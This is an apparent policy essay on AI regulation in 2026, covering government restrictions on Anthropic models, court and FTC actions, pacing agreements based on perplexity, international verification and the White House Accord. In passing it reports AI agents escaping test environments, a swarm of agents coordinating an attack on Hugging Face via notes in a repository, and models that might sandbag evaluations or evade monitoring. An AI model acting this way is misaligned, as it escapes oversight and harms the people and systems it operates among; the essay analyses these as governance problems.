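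Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group that protects computer networks. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that the government claimed to have found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw did not justify such a drastic step, but it disabled both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

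The government stopped Fable 5 three days after release, far sooner than an ordinary lawsuit could have, and that speed is an advantage if a model is dangerous. But there was no published standard for how serious a flaw had to be to justify stopping a model. Albergotti points out that every AI model has been jailbroken, meaning that some user has found a way past its safeguards. A rule against any jailbreak would ban every model. When FAR.AI attacked four leading models in July, Fable 5's safeguards held and those of two rivals failed. Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards by then, and a flaw matters more in a more capable model, but without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped the right model.

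The restrictions probably cost Anthropic far more than any state fine could. If they reduced its revenue by 5% for 18 days, the loss was about $116 million. The sudden loss of the models also reportedly renewed efforts abroad to depend less on American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

On 4 August the White House presented its voluntary evaluation framework to a few large companies, which accepted it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports details from people familiar with the framework. Developers may submit a closed model for up to 30 days before release if it is "state-of-the-art" and poses a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define either term. Several officials share the review, rather than one agency running it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which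 spares their developers a delay but may push customers toward models that look government-approved.

The administration did not plan to publish the framework. It has a good reason to keep test questions secret, but not the definition of a covered model or the grounds for an objection, because developers need to know those to comply.

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually favors free markets, also calls the system "de facto licensing". The companies agreed to the reviews, but they had just watched Anthropic lose the use of two models and had reason to doubt that they could safely refuse.

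### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department shows the danger of political use. During contract negotiations, Anthropic asked that the military not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered its models too unreliable, or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security and announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

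A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon did so, making agreements with xAI, Google and other companies. But Hegseth's declaration also tried to take away Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached different results:

| Law | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal district court in California | The judge blocked the designation temporarily on 26 March and permanently on 27 August, finding that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. |
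| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal appeals court in Washington | The court upheld the designation on 25 September. |

So the Defense Department can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems, but it can't enforce Hegseth's order to contractors. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case.

Judicial review helped here. The first ruling came within a month, but that is still a long time to keep a frontier model off the market, and a final decision took six months. Because of the appeals court's ruling, the case also doesn't establish that every part of the government's action was unlawful. But a president who can direct the Commerce Department could use a power to block models in a similar dispute. Albergotti raised the possibility that the June restrictions were retribution for this dispute, though no evidence has established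 that.

Equal treatment would be the most useful of Anthropic's three safeguards in such a case, because a dispute over military contracts has nothing to do with a model's test results.

### Enforcing the laws that already exist

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. A voluntary commitment may therefore have legal force if a company advertises that it keeps the commitment but does not. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic expected the inquiry to bring significant costs and perhaps change how it designs its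 models.

The FTC can subpoena evidence that no voluntary audit would reach. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. It also has no power to approve models, and a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the FTC's members, so its inquiries carry the same political risk as any other federal power.

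California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, doesn't depend on the president. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen hundreds of AI agents organize an attack before. But Nolan cites an account of a talk by OpenAI's own researchers, who traced the incident back to early May, about two months before the attack, when agents struggling with security tasks had begun leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. If anyone at OpenAI had noticed the notes at the time, the state's case would be much stronger.

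The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would make such cases simpler. Khan argues that liability would create consequences for developers that breach their other duties, provided Congress turns the principle into a workable standard. For example, the law would have to settle whether OpenAI is liable for harm that occurs after a customer removes a safeguard. Under Anthropic's framework, complying with federal rules would not by itself shield a company from liability under state law. This matters because evaluators can miss faults, and a company might otherwise stop looking for them once it had passed an evaluation.

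### When the power to block is worth the delay

A watchdog that can block models will sometimes block safe ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often its tests are wrong and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that 1,000 models come up for review and ten of them are dangerous. The tests catch eight of the ten but also wrongly flag 99 safe models, one in ten. Each needless delay costs $1 billion, counting both the developer's lost sales and what its customers lose. (All these numbers are invented.)

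Blocking every flagged model would then cost $99 billion in needless delay and prevent eight disasters, which is worthwhile if the average disaster would cost more than about $12.4 billion. That break-even cost would fall to about $1.2 billion if the tests wrongly flagged only one safe model in 100. With the original tests, it would rise to about $125 billion if only one model in 1,000 were dangerous. A power to block therefore makes most sense for the few dangers that could cause enormous harm, and better tests make it useful against smaller ones.

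A watchdog that could only publish would issue the same 107 warnings and leave the decision to the developers. Publication would be the better system if developers held back the eight dangerous models and released the 99 safe ones, because it would prevent the same disasters without needless delay. They might do this, since they know their models best. But if a disaster costs $100 billion, ignoring one correct warning would do about as much damage as all 99 needless delays. In a race, each developer has a reason to believe that the warning about its own model is a false alarm.

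Relying on publication also rewards developers that ignore warnings, because they win sales from rivals that heed them. A watchdog with the power to block can hold both back. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow and asked for binding government standards.

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on how quickly someone corrects it. If an appeal released safe models after a week instead of a month, the needless delays in the example would do about a quarter as much harm. A sensible law might let the agency block a model for up to 30 days on its own authority if it publishes its reasons, and require a court's approval for anything longer.

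Congress must also decide what happens if the agency runs out of time. Letting the developer release the model anyway, as OpenAI's plan would, rewards anyone who keeps the agency short of money. If the developer has to wait, a shortage of money halts the industry. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster than building a private industry to do it. At $1 million each, 150 testers would cost $150 million a year, less than the $208 million a month's delay costs the company in the fine example.

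## Agreeing limits with rivals and other countries

A watchdog can block a release only where the law gives it authority. If the watchdog holds back one company, customers can switch to a rival, and the rival can rent the computers the first company has stopped using. If one country slows all its developers, work continues abroad. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) expects a pause by a single developer to accomplish little, and quotes Anthropic's view that it "would change who the front-runner is".

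Under a pacing agreement, rivals slow down together so that none falls behind the others. It needs a measure of how capable models are or how fast they are improving, a limit on that measure, a way to check that everyone stays within it, and a response if someone doesn't. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. The letter set a rough limit but included no means of checking compliance and no penalty. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

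### The proposals of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the September call to slow down. He did so because AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable, badly aligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

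Amodei does not want training to stop. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Every frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
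2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step provides a way to check compliance but no penalty. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank examiners, Amodei's precedent, work only because the government can punish the bank. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering.

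On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

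In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their essay, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also has some experience of acting alone. After an agent escaped from a test environment in September, the company paused work on its strongest models, according to Constantin. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost".

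### How perplexity works

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it has not seen before, and that a lower score is better. If a test text has *N* tokens and the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

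log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Researchers also call this number the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code. The first and last columns of this table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others follow from the formula:

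| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

One advantage of perplexity as a measure is that a developer can calculate it after pretraining, before turning the model into a useful product. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computation would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers it to computation for this reason.

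But in the third column, only about ten percentage points separate the first ChatGPT from a model that can do groundbreaking mathematics, so small measurement errors matter. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which score, so any first limit would be partly a guess.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks and includes his figures.

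**Loss misses much of what makes a model capable.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This can greatly improve the model without changing the loss of the underlying pretrained model. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which supports Kaplan. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that period's progress.

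**Developers can game it.** Companies usually want their models to look better than they are on tests, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse. Kaplan thinks they could very easily raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Changing how text is divided into tokens is enough to do this. If a model's total prediction error on a text is 200 and its developer divides the text into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.8. An equally good model that used longer tokens, and so divided the same text into 200, would score 1.0 and could be allowed under a limit that had blocked the first. Measuring the error per character would prevent this trick, but not other ways of raising the loss.

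If an agreement limited only pretraining, companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have more reason to improve everything else. Halving the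 speed would still matter a lot to anyone who wants more time, so Kaplan's first objection is a reason to add other measures rather than discard the limit.

He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger, but they take longer to measure, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on the tests. A complete agreement could combine the two kinds of measure. The right-hand column here is invented:

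| Part | What Altman and Brockman propose | A version that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Perplexity, alongside other measurements | Prediction error per character on a secret text, plus tests of AI research and of evading monitors |
| Limit | No first limit yet | No developer trains a model past a stated score on any of the three until its monitors catch 95% of staged sabotage attempts |
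| Check | Nobody named | Embedded evaluators test every model, including those the company uses only internally |
| Response to breach | None stated | The company stops training the model within a day, and a regulator blocks its releases until the evaluators confirm that it has stopped |

The response to a breach is the hardest part of an agreement to design. If one company's breach releases all the others from the limit, the race restarts. If the others remain bound and the violator goes unpunished, it gets ahead. Penalizing only the violator avoids both outcomes, but rivals have no authority to penalize each other.

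### Why the agreement might be illegal

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. Courts judge most business agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as such an agreement, and that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

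He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then pause work on similar models.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | There is no agreement. |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still reduces another's output. |
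| The developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High | Competitors have promised each other to supply less. |

Courts might not excuse the pause on the grounds that it protects the public. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as necessary for safety, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust law. Felstead allows that judges might treat catastrophic risk differently, but a company relying on that would still face years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiff's loss.

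On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first suit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

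The leaders endorsed an idea but didn't set any limit or divide up any work, which makes the plaintiffs' case harder. A later plaintiff would have much better evidence if the companies adopted a common perplexity limit. That may be why Kaplan describes OpenAI's plan as something companies "could individually" adopt, although a court would also look at what they did.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. He also sought a narrow antitrust waiver for discussions of safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also fears that a broad exemption would become a cover for ordinary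 collusion, and wants guidance on when regulators would weigh a pause's benefits.

Guidance is quicker than legislation and easier to correct, but it covers only how federal regulators will act. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so guidance would not have prevented the September case. It suits talks about test methods and incidents, where the legal risk is already fairly low. A law is safer for a binding limit on output. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Amodei seems to have moved in this direction. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that he published in November, which include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

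Another route is the standards body that Hassabis proposes, which could coordinate a slowdown itself, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Developers would then answer to a government-supervised body instead of bargaining with each other. The supervision would have to be real, because a board that competitors control can itself break antitrust law, as North Carolina's dental board did.

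### Proposals for an international body

No American law can bind a developer that trains and sells its models entirely abroad. In May 2026 OpenAI said it supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would set safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on dangerous uses. A month later Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organization should make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. In September Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared standards.

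Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms, Axios reported in July. They differ about when to involve China. Amodei would start with democracies, which trust each other more and have most of the leading developers. Hassabis would start with an American body whose standards other countries would later adopt, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why China would heed that body. Including China from the beginning would slow agreement, but it would also give China a reason to obey rules it had helped to write.

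The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such a coalition is too narrow to govern risks as large as those Amodei describes. It calls for a UN process on verification and for a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. Existing UN work is much more modest. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarizes research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both cover only non-military uses, and neither can inspect a company. They could help countries agree on what the dangers are before they negotiate.

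Mutual recognition would be a smaller step, in which two countries agree on how to test a model and each accepts the other's results. The United States and the European Union already do this with inspections of drug factories. For AI, it would spare developers duplicate tests and help countries that cannot afford their own laboratory. But one lax tester could let a dangerous model into every market the agreement covers. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, European regulators reviewed the aircraft themselves instead of relying on the American review. An agreement on AI should preserve the right to do the same.

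American and Chinese testers are unlikely to accept each other's results soon, especially on weapons. But they can already check some of each other's work. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and test them, as Ivanov did using perplexity. This works only after release, when it is too late to recall a dangerous model.

### Would China race ahead?

The objection is most serious if a small lead can grow by itself. If AI systems are about to take over most AI research, the first country to reach that point could use them to extend its lead in both military technology and commerce. If American companies slowed down and China secretly did not, the advantage would pass to a government that neither American voters nor inspectors can hold to account. On this view, one false promise could do more harm than any delay would prevent, and the Chinese government could not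 remove that risk with statements alone.

The size of the American lead limits how long American companies can slow down without being overtaken. If they halved their speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, China would gain a month every two months. But if half of China's progress depended on copying American models, that half would slow down with them, and China's overall speed would fall by a quarter.

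| American lead at the start | Months until China draws level, if it does not slow | Months until China draws level, if it slows by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 14 | 28 |
| 14 months | 28 | 56 |

If the United States develops AI at half speed, every two months of slowdown delay the frontier by one month. Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China at seven months, so the United States could delay the frontier by seven months before China caught up, or by 14 months if China slowed by a quarter. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two and also wants to keep the American lead, which would require China to slow down considerably too.

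Sources disagree about how much China depends on copying American models. In September 2026 US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling these models on an industrial scale. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. People who attribute China's progress to distillation have less reason to fear an American slowdown, because Chinese companies would have fewer new advances to copy.

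The stronger reply is that a shortage of chips would limit how fast China could exploit a temporary lead. Automated research would need a great deal of computing power, and Huawei produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does. This reply depends on export controls continuing to work, and it weakens if better methods let developers do more with fewer chips.

There is also some evidence that China's leaders see AI as a danger. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence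 explosion could threaten human survival. These statements make negotiation more promising, but they don't show that China would accept a limit, just as American executives' support for slowing down doesn't show that their companies would.

Open-weight models limit what any agreement can do. Once a model's weights are public, people in any country can train it further to improve it, whatever their governments have signed. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months open models could have today's dangerous cyber abilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones. An agreement between the leading developers would delay this only if it also covered the developers that publish their weights, many of which are Chinese.

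The objection therefore defeats the case for a long, unconditional American halt. It is much weaker against a slowdown short enough to keep the United States ahead, or against a limit that lapses if China has not accepted an equivalent one by a set date.

### What inspectors could verify across borders

Large data centers are hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines that satellites can photograph. Outsiders have already used public evidence to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Whether such evidence would reveal a forbidden training run depends on the run's size.

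An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the state laws, would take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days and draw 40 megawatts, as much as a large industrial site. The hypothetical distiller's model, at 5 × 10²⁴ operations, would need about 1,450 chips and two megawatts over the same period, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Even the larger run could go unnoticed inside a one-gigawatt data center that mostly serves customers, because it would use only 4% of the power.

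| What an agreement might need to know | From outside the country | With inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data center exists and how much power it can use | Yes, roughly | Yes |
| How many advanced chips it contains | An estimate | Yes, by counting them |
| Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers | No | Probably, if the usage records are complete |
| Whether an unreleased model is within a capability limit | No | Yes, if inspectors can run it and it does not hide its abilities |
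| Whether a small secret run has distilled another model | No | Only if inspectors know where to look |
| Whether someone has kept a copy of a banned model | No | No |

An agreement that governments could verify today would limit large concentrations of chips. An agreement based on perplexity would need inspectors who work inside the companies and have access to unreleased models, and no government allows a rival that access.

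### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual model for such inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. They try to detect in time if anyone diverts enough material for a bomb (eight kilograms of plutonium, by the agency's estimate). If a country breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the Security Council.

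Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in ways that would make limits easier to verify. Very few companies can make them, a dangerous project needs large quantities, and inspectors can count them. But checking only declared sites is not enough. Iraq passed International Atomic Energy Agency inspections while it ran a secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work, but it applies only to countries that accept it. Although inspectors raised the alarm about North Korea's program, no one stopped it, and the country expelled them in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

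The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails in three ways. Uranium can't be copied, but a thief can copy a model's weights in hours and leave the original in place. An inspector who reads training records may learn how to build a better model, whereas weighing plutonium reveals little about how to build a reactor. The treaty also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and mainly restrains everyone else, while an AI agreement would have to restrain the leaders in AI.

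The United States and the Soviet Union accepted mutual inspection while they were the leading nuclear powers. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could measure whatever came out of the gate. A new AI model can leave a data center over a network cable, so inspectors would have to work inside.

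## Assessing the White House Accord

The six companies that signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 promised to control their own models and to hire someone to check that the controls work. They did not agree to any limit on capabilities or to government inspectors. The document is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

### What the companies promised

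Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers" that each company agreed to:

1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
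3. **An outside check.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but they did not promise to hold back a model that fails. Every signer except Nvidia had made a promise of that kind in Seoul in 2024, and the Accord does not cancel or repeat it.

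Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Microsoft builds its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

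The idea came from Zuckerberg, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. According to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg had talked to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft. Companies that write their own rules have an interest in making them easy to follow. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the signers were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

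The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, the companies agreed on five deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The first two columns follow Stan's list:

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell whether a company met it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team, and some signers already have one |
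| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company names the auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, because the company has to announce it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Hardly, because a company that only tried would have kept its word |

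The order of these deadlines is awkward. An auditor could start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. If a company hires its auditor on the last day, the board committee would review compliance only 31 days later. Even a limited audit takes a few weeks to a few months, so the committee would probably have to rely on what managers told it. A second meeting after the auditor reports would solve this, but the December deadlines don't include one.

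### Six tests

The table compares the Accord with the White House commitments of 2023. A score of 0 means an element is missing, 1 means it is partly present, and 2 means an outsider could rely on it. The scores measure what the companies promised, not how well they kept their promises, and another assessor could reasonably change some of them by a point.

| Test | 2023 commitments | The Accord, with its December deadlines |
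|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1: sixteen companies, with Microsoft and Amazon but without xAI | 1: six companies, with xAI but without Microsoft and Amazon |
| Precision | 1: a few concrete duties among many vague ones | 1: dated steps, but no definition of "robust" controls |
| Information given to the public | 1: a promise to publish what models can and cannot do | 0: a roadmap, but no results |
| Quality of the check | 1: outside red-teaming of models | 1: an outside assessment of controls, with no minimum access |
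| Independence of the checker | 0: no safeguards for it | 1: reports go to independent directors, but the company can choose the auditor |
| Consequences of failure | 0: none | 0: none |
| **Total out of 12** | **4** | **4** |

The main gain in coverage since 2023 is xAI, whose safeguards failed FAR.AI's test in July. The Accord also applies during training, which matters because the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. But joining is voluntary, and no Chinese or European developer has signed.

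The Accord would have scored 0 for precision in September, because "robust" is too vague to audit. The December dates earn it a point. The minimum standards due in January could earn another, but only if they are specific and the companies publish them.

**Public disclosure.** The signers wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the auditor's findings go to the board, and no company has to publish them. The roadmap will describe plans, not results. California's law already requires large developers to publish more than the accord does.

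**Quality of the check.** The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests would therefore be operating as intended if it let the other half through. A good auditor would object to such a filter, but the Accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the controls are strong enough. It also sets no minimum for the auditor's access, so an audit below the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels might satisfy it.

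**Independence of the checker.** Managers will find it harder to suppress a bad report if independent directors also receive it. Apart from that, the Accord leaves open all five questions about a checker's independence. A company can choose, pay and dismiss its auditor, keep the report secret, and hire the auditor's staff afterward. The Accord also doesn't stop an evaluator from reviewing controls it helped design, a case the head of an assessment firm raises in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026).

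**Consequences of failure.** Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims.

The totals are equal because the Accord's signers offered a more independent checker than in 2023 but promised the public less information. Neither set of promises scores a 2 on anything. Someone who values an audit of a company's controls much more than red-teaming would put the Accord ahead.

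### Would it have prevented the July break-in?

By the time the Accord was signed, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other systems. The Accord's clause on hacking responds to these incidents, so a fair test of the four layers is whether they would have stopped the worst ones.

Basu and Duball both cite a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the Hugging Face attack. If the report is right, OpenAI had people who saw the danger but could not make the company act. An internal team with real power might have made it act, and a board committee might have heard the warnings directly. But OpenAI's existing safety committee did not prevent the attack. The Accord would probably have made the warnings harder to ignore without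 obliging anyone to follow them.

### The case for the Accord

The Accord went from Zuckerberg's idea to a signed document in about a week, and all six companies should have an outside auditor by January. None of the three main bills in Congress could achieve that so soon.

The six signers are also, as Huang said after the meeting, "moving together as one". A joint promise can help if the race is an assurance game. But hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer very little, so competition was never likely to prevent it. Delaying a model after a bad audit is expensive, and the Accord doesn't commit the other five to wait while one company fixes the problems.

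Supporters can also hope that the Accord will become law. The signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as weighing binding regulation. However, Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Johnson considers an earlier set of House proposals "rendered obsolete". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. A later Congress could still write the four layers into law, and it would have some experience of how they worked.

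Even a voluntary code may have some legal weight. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", though he doubts that self-regulation will solve the problem. After an accident, a court might ask why a company had not taken precautions it had publicly called critical.

Two of the signers, Zuckerberg and Amodei, called the Accord a start. David Sacks called the meeting "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". The Accord created no institution, whereas the 1944 Bretton Woods conference on economic cooperation led to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which have their own staff, money and rules.

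### The case against it, and who is making it

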